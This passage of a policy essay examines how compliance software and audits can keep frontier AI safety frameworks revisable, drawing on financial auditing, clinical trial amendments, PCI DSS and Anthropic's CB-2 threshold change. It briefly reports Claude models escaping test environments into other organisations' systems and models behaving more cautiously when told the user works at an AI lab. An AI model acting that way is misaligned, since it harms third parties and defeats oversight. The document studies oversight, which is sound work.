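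The accord's original text allowed an "auditor or evaluator". The December statement mentions only an auditor. This may be loose drafting, but the difference matters because an accountant who can confirm that a lab ran its biology test may not notice that the test has become too easy.

Access is also in dispute. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo agrees that auditors need to talk to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he fears that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei would let Anthropic redact sensitive information, but not findings merely because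 they were unfavourable. Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

An outsider who spends every day in the lab would be more likely to notice an outdated control than one who visits once a year with a checklist. Financial auditors face a similar problem, and the United States responded by having a public body, the PCAOB, inspect them. The accord has no equivalent body to inspect AI auditors, or to tell them all at once to stop doing unnecessary work, as the PCAOB told financial auditors in 2007. Each lab would have to negotiate with its own auditor, who would have little to gain from agreeing to test less.

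### Accurate accounts and frontier risk

Researchers can check whether Section 404 audits gave any warning of errors that came to light later, which isn't yet possible for any AI audit. Accounts contain plenty of judgement, but there are agreed rules for preparing them, and serious errors often emerge eventually. A study described by the American Accounting Association (2017) compared some 14,000 audit opinions on companies' controls with frauds revealed over the next three years. Companies with material weaknesses in their controls were more likely to have a fraud that had not yet been discovered.

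Nobody could do the same for catastrophic AI risk. Suppose the six companies in the accord operated for five years without a catastrophe. That would be 30 company-years, but even if each company had a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe every year, there would still be about a

(1 − 0.095)^30 ≈ 5 percent

chance of seeing none. So a clean record could not rule out a risk that everybody would consider intolerable, let alone show which controls had helped.

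Smaller incidents are more common and might serve as a partial measure. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. An auditor could ask whether the lab's controls would have caught each one, and which tests had never caught anything. But a lab judged by its number of incidents would have less reason to look for them, and past incidents may be a poor guide to the dangers of the next model.

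A model can also react to being measured, a problem accountants don't have because a bank balance is the same whoever asks for it. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but told them they were talking to different people. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when told the user worked at an AI lab. Chiodo therefore wants auditors to sample models' behaviour when they don't think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real use does not reveal new problems before they happen.

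These differences make it harder to remove an outdated control from a frontier framework than from a financial one. The SEC could measure what companies saved after 2007, ask investors whether they had lost confidence, and rely on inspectors to find where auditors had cut too much. A lab that wants to retire an old biology test can measure the savings but has almost none of the other evidence. Its safety team may be quite sure that the test is no longer informative and still be unable to prove to an auditor that dropping it is safe.

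## Clinical trials: changing a protocol that is built into software

Every clinical trial follows a protocol, a written plan that sets out who may take part, what treatment they get and what staff must measure. Software that hospital staff use every day now contains much of that plan. The company or institution responsible for a trial, called the sponsor, often changes the protocol while the trial is running, and then has to change the software too. Trials therefore provide a measurement of how long the software part of a rule change takes, which the cases of SOC 2, ISO 27001 and Sarbanes-Oxley could not. It takes about a month on average, while getting every ethics committee to approve the change takes much longer.

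### From a protocol to a data capture system

Trials of new drugs usually take place at many hospitals and clinics, known as sites. An ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) must approve the protocol before a site enrols anyone. Site staff then type participants' results into an electronic data capture system, which a data manager has built from the protocol.

The system consists largely of forms, with a box for each measurement. A visit schedule opens each form when it is due, such as a blood test form in week four. Many boxes accept only certain values, so a nurse who enters an age of 180 gets an error message or an automatic query asking for a correction. In a shoulder surgery trial described in *A pilot multicenter randomized controlled trial comparing Bankart repair and remplissage*, the system checks the type and range of each entry and skips questions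 that don't apply. Staff at the coordinating centre then query anything missing, implausible or inconsistent.

Other systems rely on the same rules. One assigns participants to treatments at random, and another may track the drug supply, so a single limit in the protocol can appear in several systems.

A protocol should lose less than a frontier safety framework when it is encoded. It is written for strangers at dozens of sites who must all follow it the same way, and "aged 18 or over" fits easily into a field. But protocols can also be vague. STRIVE-ON, a trial of an infusion for patients with bleeding around the brain, began with main outcomes that its investigators later called "extremely poorly defined". According to *Description of STRIVE-ON Study Protocol*, they simplified those outcomes in two amendments before the first patient enrolled. They later clarified what counted as low blood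 pressure because sites kept asking.

### One amendment from start to finish

STRIVE-ON's fourth amendment allowed more time between a patient's admission to hospital and random assignment to a treatment. Suppose the limit had been 48 hours and the sponsor raised it to 72. (These figures are invented, as are the details of the software work below.)

The sponsor writes the new text, gives it a version number and a date, and sends it to the regulator and the ethics committees. Meanwhile, the data manager looks for every place that contains the old limit, which might include the eligibility form, the automatic query, the system that assigns treatments and a weekly report of ineligible patients. If the data manager updates the form but misses the assignment system, a nurse with a patient admitted 60 hours ago will see "eligible" on one screen and a refusal on the next.

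A tester then enters 47, 48, 49, 71, 72 and 73 hours, once for a site on the old version and once for a site on the new one. The system should refuse 49 hours at the first site and accept it at the second. The tester also checks that the update hasn't altered the records of patients who enrolled earlier or produced a large number of queries about them. Somebody signs the test report, and the new version is ready for release.

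The sponsor can't release the change everywhere at once, because approvals arrive on different days. *SAVER*, the protocol for a trial in patients with precancerous changes in the mouth, states that sites will implement an amendment only after the necessary approvals, and that the coordinating centre will make sure each site has returned its paperwork. Each site also has to train its staff on the new limit. If an amendment affects what existing participants agreed to, they must give consent again.

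The software has to apply both versions of the protocol until every site's committee has approved the change. A site whose committee hasn't approved it is right to keep refusing patients after 48 hours. The software lags only if it still enforces the old limit at a site that has approval. Switching every site on the same day would avoid this lag but break the rules at sites still waiting for approval.

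### How often protocols change

The best figures come from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. In 2022 it collected data on 950 protocols and 2,188 amendments from 16 drug companies and contract research organisations, which run trials for sponsors. *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact* (Getz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that 76 percent of the protocols had at least one amendment, up from 57 percent in the centre's 2015 study. The average number of amendments per protocol rose from 2.1 to 3.3.

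Most of these changes are substantial. Kenneth Getz, who directs the centre, writes in Applied Clinical Trials' *Shining a Light on the Inefficiencies in Amendment Implementation* (2023) that the companies defined a substantial amendment as a global change that needs approval within the company, then from a regulator and an ethics committee. About a quarter of the substantial amendments came before the first participant's first visit, which people in the industry attribute partly to rushing to finish the protocol.

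The companies judged 77 percent of the amendments unavoidable, most often because a regulator had asked for a change or the trial's strategy had changed. *Common Clinical Trial Amendments, why they are submitted* cites earlier studies by Getz and colleagues in which between a third and 45 percent of amendments were avoidable. The difference may be due to regulators becoming more demanding, but the companies coded their own data and had some reason to call a change unavoidable.

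It took an average of 260 days to get from recognising the need for an amendment to the last ethics approval. For 215 of those days, different sites were working from different versions of the protocol. Getz's article gives a second starting point for the 260 days, the date when the company approved the amendment internally. If that is the right one, the total leaves out the time the company spent deciding what to change.

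Costs are harder to establish. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*, a review of 100 British trials, cites American estimates from 2016 that implementing an amendment cost between $141,000 and $535,000 on average. At those prices, 3.3 amendments would cost between about $470,000 and $1.8 million per trial. Cole and Thurmond (2026), in *Navigating Protocol Amendments*, cite Tufts for a direct cost of up to $1 million per amendment to a large, late-stage (Phase III) trial, with nearly three months of delay. All these figures cover the whole process and don't separate out spending on software.

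### How much of the delay is software

A separate Tufts survey measured how long the software work alone took. Harper, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Pain Points in Clinical Data Management*, analysed answers from 194 people whose organisations used data capture systems. On average, a trial's database took 69.4 days to build after the sponsor approved the final protocol. Later updates took an average of 28.5 days to put into service if they were planned and 29.9 days if not. Eighty-five percent of respondents cited protocol amendments as a cause of such updates.

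The answers varied widely and were respondents' estimates rather than system records. IBM Watson Health funded the survey and helped design it. Still, the figure makes it possible to compare the software work with the other steps.

| Step | What the studies found | Who controls the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval for all sites | 215 days from the first approval to the last | Ethics committees |
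| Software update | About 29 days | The sponsor and its software supplier |
| New consent | 89 days from the company's final approval until the first participant consents again | The sponsor, ethics committees and sites |
| Budgets, contracts and other start-up work | Often over 90 extra days if the amendment arrives before a site opens | Sponsors and sites |

The 215 days run from one ethics approval to another, so they include no software delay. The Phase III trials in the Tufts sample averaged 120 sites in 14 countries, and the period ends only when the last committee approves. British reviewers alone handled 7,175 substantial amendments in 2021/22, almost three for every new study.

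The first ethics approval comes after about 45 days (260 − 215). If the 260 days start with the company's internal approval, as the 89 days do, then roughly 44 days (89 − 45) pass between the first ethics approval and the first participant's new consent. An average software update takes about two weeks less than that. The sponsor could also start the update while the committees are still deciding, but it would have to redo some work if a committee asked for different wording. This calculation is rough because it combines averages from two surveys.

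Staff at the sites don't seem to regard software as the main obstacle either. Cole and Thurmond counted what 122 representatives of sites and sponsors brought up in a 90-minute workshop in December 2025, and none of the six themes was software. Budget and contract negotiations came first with 82 mentions, followed by effects on timelines with 77 and gaps in communication with 70.

Sites often receive an amendment without an updated budget, so they can't tell who will pay for an extra scan. Some refuse to process an amendment until every document has arrived, while others go ahead "at risk" before payment is agreed. The workshop was run by WCG, a company that sells services to trials. People who negotiate contracts may never see the work of rebuilding a database. When the participants discussed software, they mostly saw it as helpful. High-performing sites increasingly used trial management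 systems to coordinate their clinical and financial work, and dashboards and alerts to spot delays.

A frontier developer can revise its voluntary framework without the agreement of 120 sites or any ethics committees, so the month of software work is the only part of the delay that would apply to it. That month is slightly longer than the shortest gap between versions of Anthropic's policy.

### Validation and the cost of a small change

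Changing 48 to 72 takes an engineer a few minutes. Much of the remaining month is probably spent on validation, the documented proof that a system works as intended.

In the United States, the requirement comes from 21 CFR Part 11. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, issued the regulation in 1997 to set out when it would trust electronic records as much as paper ones. Section 11.10, *Controls for closed systems* in the eCFR, requires organisations to validate their systems for accuracy, reliability and "consistent intended performance". They must also keep an audit trail, a time-stamped log of every change to a record, and control revisions to the system's documentation. Where appropriate, the system must enforce the order of steps, as a gate would in a compliance tool.

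A cautious company might respond to the 48-hour change with a written request, a risk assessment, a revised specification, a test script with expected results, a screenshot of each test, a summary report and several signatures. Most of that work is the same whether the release contains one change or ten. Suppose each release needs 15 days of testing and paperwork, and each change adds one day. Five changes released separately would take

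5 × (15 + 1) = 80 days of work,

but only 15 + 5 = 20 days if the company released them together. Cole and Thurmond recommend combining amendments where possible, for this sort of reason. It saves a great deal of effort, but the first correction has to wait until the last is ready, so the company has chosen to accept some lag. A correction that nobody thinks is worth 16 days on its own may never happen, which is deterrence.

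Companies complained about this early on. In 2003 the FDA acknowledged concerns, including about validation, that some interpretations of Part 11 would greatly increase costs and discourage innovation "without providing a significant public health benefit". Companies naturally prefer lighter rules, but the FDA took the concerns seriously enough to announce that it would not strictly enforce some of the validation requirements. It advised companies to use a documented risk assessment to decide how much validation to do.

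It is less clear that validation deters sponsors from amending protocols. The average number of amendments rose by more than half between the two Tufts studies, which would be surprising if deterrence were strong. But sponsors might have made more changes if updates had been cheaper, and many had to amend because a regulator had asked. Deterrence seems more likely for small faults in the system itself, such as a badly worded question or a check that keeps raising false queries, because a sponsor can leave those faults in place and tell the sites to work around them.

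Better software may help a little. Almost everyone in the survey by Harper and colleagues was satisfied with how their system collected data, but only 67 percent were satisfied with how it handled unplanned updates. Organisations satisfied with their system's handling of updates finished each one about five days sooner, but the survey couldn't show whether this was due to better products or better procedures.

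### What the FDA changed

The FDA's current advice for trial systems, *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024), recommends matching the amount of validation to the purpose of the system, the importance of the data and the possible effect on participants or results. This applies to the original software, settings specific to one protocol and later changes. On that reasoning, a new limit on who can receive an experimental drug needs careful testing, while a spelling correction on a form needs hardly any.

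FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) goes into more detail, but it covers the systems that medical device makers use in production and quality management, not trial databases. It addresses the same problem of companies producing more proof than the risk justifies.

Under this guidance, a manufacturer first asks whether a feature's failure could foreseeably make a device unsafe. If so, the manufacturer might use scripted tests, with each step and expected result written beforehand. If not, a tester can explore the feature freely and note what goes wrong. The FDA recommends using the system's existing logs instead of screenshots, and recording only the evidence needed to show that the feature works.

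One of its examples is a spreadsheet for graphing defects. The tester creates, updates and deletes some analyses, and finds that typing text into a number field causes an error. The manufacturer adds a rule that allows only numbers, and the tester tries again. The full record is about a page long.

In another pair of examples, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, a mistake by the software should do no harm, so the manufacturer treats the feature as an intermediate risk. If the software also does the checking, the feature is high-risk and needs much stronger proof. A gate that releases a product without anyone reading the supporting evidence would also be high-risk.

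*FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* (Craven, 2025) reports that the FDA turned down industry suggestions to align the document more closely with similar guidance and left some concerns about validating certain tools unanswered. The first final version of the guidance came out only in September 2025, so it is too early to know whether manufacturers now change their software more readily.

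### Checking every entry against its source

Sponsors validate the system and also check the data that people enter into it. In source data verification, a monitor visits a site and compares entries in the trial database with the patients' medical records. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a literature review, traces the earliest reported use of the practice to 1746. Sponsors long thought extensive checks were necessary, often of every entry. The review cites estimates that these checks take up 46 percent of monitors' time on site and account for 25 to 40 percent of the cost of a trial.

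Complete verification appeals for the same reason a checkbox does, which is that "100 percent checked" is easy to count and to show to an inspector. It is a weaker guide to whether the trial is sound. Data copied accurately from an incorrect medical record still pass the check. A monitor can confirm that a nurse copied a blood pressure reading correctly, but not that the nurse measured it correctly or that the patient understood the consent form.

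Some trial teams have counted the errors that checking finds. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* describes a trial early in the COVID-19 pandemic that compared several drugs with a shared control group. After the dr arms had closed, one of the trial's funders asked for a retrospective check. Monitors examined 340,532 fields from 333 of the 1,111 patients and found errors in 1,234 of them, or 0.36 percent. The rate was higher for patients' health history, at 1.3 percent. The investigators credit the trial's systematic data collection with reducing the need for checks, so checking a less organised trial might find more errors.

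*Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring* reports a more useful measure, the number of errors that could be found only by going back to the source. The trial's critical data contained 21 such errors, which were only 2.1 percent of the entries but about 40 percent of all the errors. A sponsor that abandoned source checks completely would therefore have missed many of the errors in the data it cared about most. Whether it could accept missing errors in about 2 percent of entries depends on what the errors are, since a wrong date for a routine visit matters less than a wrong date of death.

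The checking corrects some errors, so it would be unfair to call all of it checkbox compliance. The label fits better when monitors spend as long on trivial fields as on critical ones because the target is 100 percent. Reassurance can also be a motive for checking everything. In a British trial with 533 cancer patients, described in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, the managers decided to verify everything towards the end of the study to "strengthen conclusions from the trial".

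### The move to risk-based monitoring

Many sponsors now concentrate their checks where an error would do the most harm, an approach called risk-based monitoring. Staff at a central office can also compare sites. If one hospital reports no side effects, or blood pressures that always end in zero, someone should probably visit it. *MR CLEAN-LATE, a multicenter randomized clinical trial of endovascular treatment* describes a Dutch stroke trial whose investigators planned for an independent monitor to check 25 percent of the local data against the source, a share based on an earlier risk assessment. Coordinators used automated checks for incomplete, inconsistent or invalid entries.

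The main international guideline on running trials, ICH E6, supports this approach. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the industry. The 1996 version already allowed sponsors to verify a sample of the data, and in 2016 ICH told them to take a systematic, risk-based approach to monitoring. Under the third revision, E6(R3), finalised in January 2025, sponsors should also identify the factors critical to participants' safety and to reliable results, design the trial around them, and keep their monitoring in proportion to the risks.

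Complete verification therefore went beyond what the guideline required. A compliance tool built from common practice in the 1990s might have included a field for "100 percent of entries verified", which would have turned a cautious habit into a rule. The field would have looked authoritative to anyone who hadn't read the guideline.

Software has probably helped to weaken this habit, which it did not create. When sites used paper forms, central staff had to wait for the data to arrive and for somebody to type it in. Electronic data capture lets them examine the data soon after a nurse enters it, so they can more easily decide which sites need a visit.

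### Changes that cannot wait

Sponsors normally need approval before they change how sites treat participants. Under American regulations, however, a sponsor may make a change at once if it is intended to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants. The sponsor must then notify the FDA through a protocol amendment and inform the ethics committee.

A trial's sponsor can change the protocol before reviewers approve it if the change removes an immediate danger to patients. If two patients with weak kidneys fall seriously ill after taking the drug, for example, the sponsor can tell every site that afternoon to stop giving it to such patients, and the reviewers examine the decision later. A change that would expose more people to the drug, such as relaxing a limit because recruitment is slow, has to wait for review.

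The software may still contain the old rule on the day of the emergency. The sponsor can phone and email the sites, but the system will still let a nurse who misses the message enrol a patient with weak kidneys. A safer option is to switch off enrolment, for those patients or for everybody, until the update is ready. This is a blunt measure, and fewer than 2 percent of all amendments in the Tufts data paused recruitment or halted the trial.

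Switching off enrolment does not protect people already taking the drug. Their doctors need to lower the dose or stop it, and a form that accepts only the original dose would make that harder. The system should let staff record what they did, with a reason, even when it breaks the encoded rule. Otherwise they may delay the change or enter a false dose so that the form accepts it.

### Numbered versions

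It is usually possible to find out which version of a protocol was in force on a particular day. *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of individualised exercises and foot orthoses* includes a table of every earlier version of the protocol for TREADON, a British trial of exercises and shoe inserts for heel pain. The table gives the date of each version and the reasons for the changes. Version 1.0 went to the ethics committee in September 2022, and the committee approved version 2.0 that December. Version 3.0 followed in April 2024 with a substantial amendment.

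To tell which rule applied to a particular patient, an inspector needs both the version number and the date the site put that version into effect, because sites start using new versions at different times. The inspector also needs the audit trail, which must show who changed a record, when they changed it, and the old and new values, according to the FDA's 2024 guidance. It should also include the reason for the change if there is one.

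These details matter when someone reviews a past decision. If a system replaced 48 hours with 72, a nurse's correct decision to turn away a patient at 60 hours would later look like a mistake. More seriously, if a sponsor tightened a limit after an accident and the system kept only the new value, staff who had followed the old rule would appear to have ignored a safety limit that didn't exist yet.

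### Changes agreed in advance

Some trials avoid part of the delay by deciding on possible changes before they start. In an adaptive trial, the protocol specifies when statisticians will look at the results so far and how the trial will change in response, for example by dropping a treatment that isn't working, recruiting more people or stopping early. Because the regulator and the ethics committees have already approved these options, the sponsor can usually act on one without a new amendment. The data manager can also build and test every option before the first patient arrives, so a mid-trial change doesn't require another month of software work.

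The pandemic trial tested 11 drugs over about 18 months. It closed ten of the arms when they met preset conditions for concluding that the drug was unlikely to markedly improve survival or recovery. It closed the eleventh on the sponsor's judgement that the drug, though probably safe, would need extra monitoring, which would have used up too many resources at that stage of the pandemic.

Setting the conditions beforehand also keeps investigators from raising the risk of a false positive by testing the results repeatedly. Researchers commonly accept a 5 percent risk of declaring a useless drug effective, which holds if they test the results once. If they test five times as the data accumulate and stop at the first success, the risk rises to about 14 percent. (Five unrelated tests would give 1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23 percent, but each look at a trial includes the data from earlier looks, so the results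 tend to agree.) An adaptive design corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. One standard method for five evenly spaced looks requires a result that chance alone would produce about 1.6 percent of the time at any single look, which keeps the overall risk at 5 percent.

An investigator who sees disappointing results and then changes the main outcome has no such protection, even if the change is sensible. A developer that moves a capability threshold after seeing its model's score is in a similar position, because outsiders can't tell whether it learned something about the threshold or just disliked the score.

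Advance planning works only for changes that somebody has foreseen. TREADON has an adaptive design, but its investigators still needed a substantial amendment, partly to let staff send reminders about appointment invitations after two weeks instead of always waiting four. Adaptive trials also choose between treatments using outcomes selected in advance, such as death or recovery. A frontier developer may discover that the danger comes from an ability it has never tested, which no condition written in advance would cover.

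## Ways to keep an encoded framework revisable

An adaptive trial avoids delay only for changes its designers planned. A frontier developer also has to make unplanned changes, such as adding a test for an ability that nobody had thought dangerous. Several design choices can make compliance software easier to revise, and most take little effort. They do more to reduce delays in making changes than reluctance to attempt them, because much of the difficulty of changing a framework has nothing to do with software. They also make it easier to loosen a safeguard, which is probably the best argument against them.

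### Thresholds with dates

The simplest method is never to overwrite a threshold. When an engineer changes a threshold from 60 to 50, the tool closes the old entry and adds a new one with its own version number. It also records which version the reviewer applied in each decision.

Each entry should record both the date the rule took effect and the date the software began applying it. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 26 May 2026, two days before the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the model's safety tests. If a tool had begun applying version 3.3 on 9 June, the dates would show a lag of 14 days, and somebody could search for decisions made in between, find the one on Opus 4.8 and check it by hand. If the tool kept only the current wording, nobody would know to check that decision.

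Anthropic already keeps something similar for its Roadmap. Its page of former goals includes the wording of the jailbreak goal as it stood on 19 February 2026 and the original target date of 1 January 2027, so readers can see that the company met the goal early and didn't rewrite it to match the result.

Storing old versions takes almost no space. The method fails when somebody copies the limit from the library into a spreadsheet or script, because the copy doesn't update when the library does. It also works better for numbers than for definitions, since a new definition may require a new test.

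### A source and a reason for every rule

Each record should also point to the clause it came from. When the clause changes, the tool can list every field, gate and report that depends on it, so engineers don't have to search for them. This reduces the lag between revising the framework and updating the software. It may also make teams a little less reluctant to propose revisions, because they can estimate the work first.

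The reason for the rule takes more effort to write down but is more useful. "Required by policy" doesn't help. A good reason depends on claims that could turn out to be false. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy explained why its ASL-3 security standard excluded sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's main concern about weapons at that level was that many people would use a model without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak that works on almost any request was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model.

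A reviewer can test that reasoning against later models. If a single stolen copy became enough for a small group to cause a catastrophe, the reasoning would no longer hold and the company should reconsider the exclusion, even if the policy's text hadn't changed. Dated thresholds can't reveal this kind of freezing, because the software would still match the text.

Recording the reasons for each rule takes an expert's time. It usually fails because somebody fills in the reasons afterwards to complete the form, or because nobody has the job of checking whether the facts behind the rule still hold.

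### Results that expire

A pass should expire after a set period or when the lab trains a new model. The tool should then change the status from "passed" to "needs review", and only a named person should be able to change it back. The tool should never renew a pass just because the old report is still in the folder.

A field that records only whether a model beats experts cannot distinguish between models once they all do. On one of Anthropic's biology tests, a set of virology questions with images, experts scored 0.221 on average. Anthropic reports 0.47 for Opus 4.8, 0.5 for Opus 4.7 and 0.574 for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. All three scored more than twice as high as the experts, so the field could show the same result for years. Anthropic applies safeguards against non-novel weapons to its leading public models by default, and has focused on developing better tests for novel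 weapons.

Review dates address lag and make people look again at rules whose text hasn't changed. They fail when there are too many. A lab with 200 controls and quarterly reviews would have 800 reviews a year, or more than three every working day, and staff would soon approve the controls without reading them. It makes more sense to review a capability test with each new model and a stable office procedure once a year.

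The lab also has to decide whether a release can go ahead while a check is marked "needs review". Blocking the release gives the team a reason to rush, as Anthropic's testers had under their three-month deadline, but the status means little if the release goes ahead anyway. A reasonable compromise would let an executive allow the release for a short, fixed period after writing down why.

### Room for recorded judgement

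The payment-card industry's security standard for businesses that handle card data, PCI DSS, has a formal procedure for departing from a rule. A company can follow the requirements as written, but version 4.0 also offers a "customized approach", in which the company meets a requirement's stated objective by its own method. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* explains this option.

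The customized approach takes a good deal of work. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Roles and Responsibilities for the Customized Approach*, the company has to describe its control, show through a risk analysis that it protects at least as well as the standard one, test the control, and explain how it will be monitored. The text of the standard, as reproduced by WithPCI, also requires senior managers to approve the evidence and the company to repeat the analysis at least every 12 months.

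The assessor also has to devise and document new tests, because the ordinary ones won't fit a control that the company invented. This helps guard against checkbox compliance, since nobody can complete the assessment by working down the usual list.

Some rules allow no departures. McDermott Will & Emery's *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change* cites, as one example, the ban on storing sensitive authentication data after a payment has gone through. According to Schellman, companies that assess themselves can't use the approach.

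A frontier developer could copy most of this. If its biology team found that the test with a limit of 60 measures the wrong skill, the team would state what the test is for and explain why a replacement is at least as demanding. Someone outside the team would then design a check of the replacement, and an executive would approve it for one model only. The encoded framework would then do less to discourage better tests, because the developer could use the new test now and revise the framework later. Anthropic has replaced its placeholder autonomy tasks with stronger ones, and such a route would have removed any doubt about whether it was allowed to make that change.

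Recording an exception can also be more honest than changing the rule. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. A recorded exception would let the lab release the model and keep the threshold for the next one.

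The PCI council thinks its approach works best for companies that already manage risk well. Verizon's *Enhanced validation methods and procedures* predicted that some companies would suffer unintended consequences from controls they had designed themselves. The bigger danger for a lab is that exceptions become the normal way to release a model. The lab could guard against this by requiring a proposal to revise a rule after, say, its third exception.

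### Frameworks that software can read

A vendor that encodes another organization's framework has to guess what that organization meant. The organization could remove some of the guesswork by publishing, alongside the prose, a structured file that gives each rule a permanent identifier, its dates and its exact text. A tool could then load a revision the day it appeared, and different tools would start from the same interpretation.

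The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) created a format for this, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). NIST released the first full version in 2021 and publishes its main catalogue of federal security controls in the format. A separate file, called a profile, selects controls from the catalogue and sets their values, so an organisation can change a value without rewriting the control.

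Adoption has been slow. In July 2024 the White House budget office gave federal agencies two years to ensure their compliance tools could read and produce OSCAL or a successor. That deadline fell five years after the first full version of OSCAL.

FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, began a more ambitious reform called 20x in 2025. Providers show that they achieve a fairly short list of security outcomes, using automatically collected evidence where possible, and write much less about each control. The first pilot approved about a dozen services within months, and FedRAMP revised the list several times during 2025. This suggests that a machine-readable scheme can change quickly while companies are using it. But the pilot was for low-risk services whose providers had volunteered, and software can directly check many of the outcomes, such as those for encryption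 and access.

A frontier framework would need a more limited file, one that carries dates, approvals and identifiers but leaves capability thresholds as text. If a lab published "biology score below 60" as a machine-readable rule, every tool that loaded the file would spread a number that the lab might abandon within months. The lab should also state that the prose framework prevails if the file disagrees with it. Even then, the lab would have to approve two documents for each revision, which would slightly further discourage revising.

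### Contract terms

A lab that buys its software can put some of these protections in the contract. One term would give the vendor 14 days to load a revised framework and let the lab make the change itself if the vendor is late. With Anthropic's recent revisions, shortening the update time from 90 days to 14 would have reduced the time the software was out of date from 270 days to 70.

A vendor might meet a two-week deadline for loading a revised framework by carelessly mapping old results onto the new clauses, so the contract should count a revision as loaded only when the lab has approved how the vendor handled every changed clause. A vendor with few frontier customers would probably also charge a lot to guarantee that deadline.

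Another term would guarantee data export, because a lab that can't take its records elsewhere may put up with a tool that makes revision difficult. The export needs to include old versions, reasons and approvals, since a list of current statuses would be almost useless to an investigator. The lab could test the export once a year by reconstructing one past decision from the exported files.

### One threshold before and after version 3.3

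Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons, shows how these features would work together. The old wording dates from version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). Version 3.3 replaced it on 26 May.

| Field | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 24 February to 25 May 2026 | From 26 May 2026 |
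| What the model can do | Significantly help people to obtain and deploy a weapon | Take the place of one of a small number (such as hundreds) of world-leading specialists, from design to dissemination |
| Whom it helps | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
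| Point of comparison | None given | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic's planned safeguards | At least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | The same |
| Stated reason | None needed for this example | To track the threat of concern better |

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The compliance software should therefore let an engineer load new wording but not approve it, and the wording should not take effect until someone attaches the board's decision.

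The change may have loosened the policy in one way, but it tightened it in another. A model that greatly sped up an expert team's work without replacing a leading specialist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. A model that could replace such a specialist in making a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one, which required far greater harm. A field for the direction of the change should therefore be set to "mixed".

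Critics have mostly seen the new threshold as a loosening. In *Claude Opus 4.8 the System Card*, Mowshowitz calls it "strictly harder" to pass and objects that Anthropic described the change as a clarification, though Anthropic calls it a revision in its own changelog. He also doubts that a well-funded state would need a world-leading virologist. "Strictly" is inaccurate because the bar for harm is lower, but he is right that the model now has to be able to do more.

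When version 3.3 took effect, the tool would have marked every earlier CB-2 finding "needs review". Those findings were in Anthropic's February risk report and in the system cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

For Mythos Preview, the reviewer could rely largely on the stored reason. Anthropic had found that the model fell short because it was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. Those weaknesses would also stop it from replacing a leading specialist, so the finding still mostly holds under the new wording. If the stored reason had been that any resulting weapon would be no worse than COVID-19, somebody would have had to decide the case again.

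Anthropic similarly believes the arguments that earlier models hadn't crossed the old threshold also apply to the new one. It made this judgement for all its past findings at once, but in the tool, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, would have to confirm it separately for each model.

Anthropic assessed Opus 4.8 under the new wording from the start. The company judged it no more capable than Mythos Preview and so ran only automated tests, without expert testers or trials involving human participants. The finding for Opus 4.8 therefore depends on the finding for Mythos Preview. The tool needs to link the two, so that anyone who overturns the Mythos Preview finding also has to reopen the one for Opus 4.8.

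*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that a model's failure to reach the new threshold doesn't show whether it reached the old one. That is a good reason to reopen decisions after a threshold changes. Anthropic can partly answer the objection because it had assessed Mythos Preview against the old wording and considers Opus 4.8 weaker overall, but Opus 4.8 scored higher on two of the biological tests. Anthropic gave its reasons for discounting both results, and the record should include those reasons.

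The change in wording gives no reason to reopen later findings. After version 3.3, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5 could help with non-novel weapons but hadn't reached CB-2, and that Mythos 5.1 hadn't reached CB-2 either. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* describes the Mythos 5.1 decision.

Anthropic doesn't have to review old threshold findings when it changes a threshold. But each risk report covers all of Anthropic's public models again, so they should get a fresh assessment within about six months. Compliance software could prompt an assessment on the day the threshold changes.

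### Changes that nobody notices

Mowshowitz didn't notice version 3.3 until he read about it in the 244-page system card, even though Anthropic had posted it on its policy page with a note of the changes and a redline, a copy marked to show differences from the previous text. If a commentator who reads these documents closely can miss a revision, a regulator or journalist could easily miss one too.

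The strongest objection to making frameworks easier to revise is that a company that can change a threshold in an afternoon may make many small, defensible changes that together weaken the policy. When each change takes months, the company will make few of them, and outsiders can examine each one. Critics already worry that safety commitments won't hold once they become expensive.

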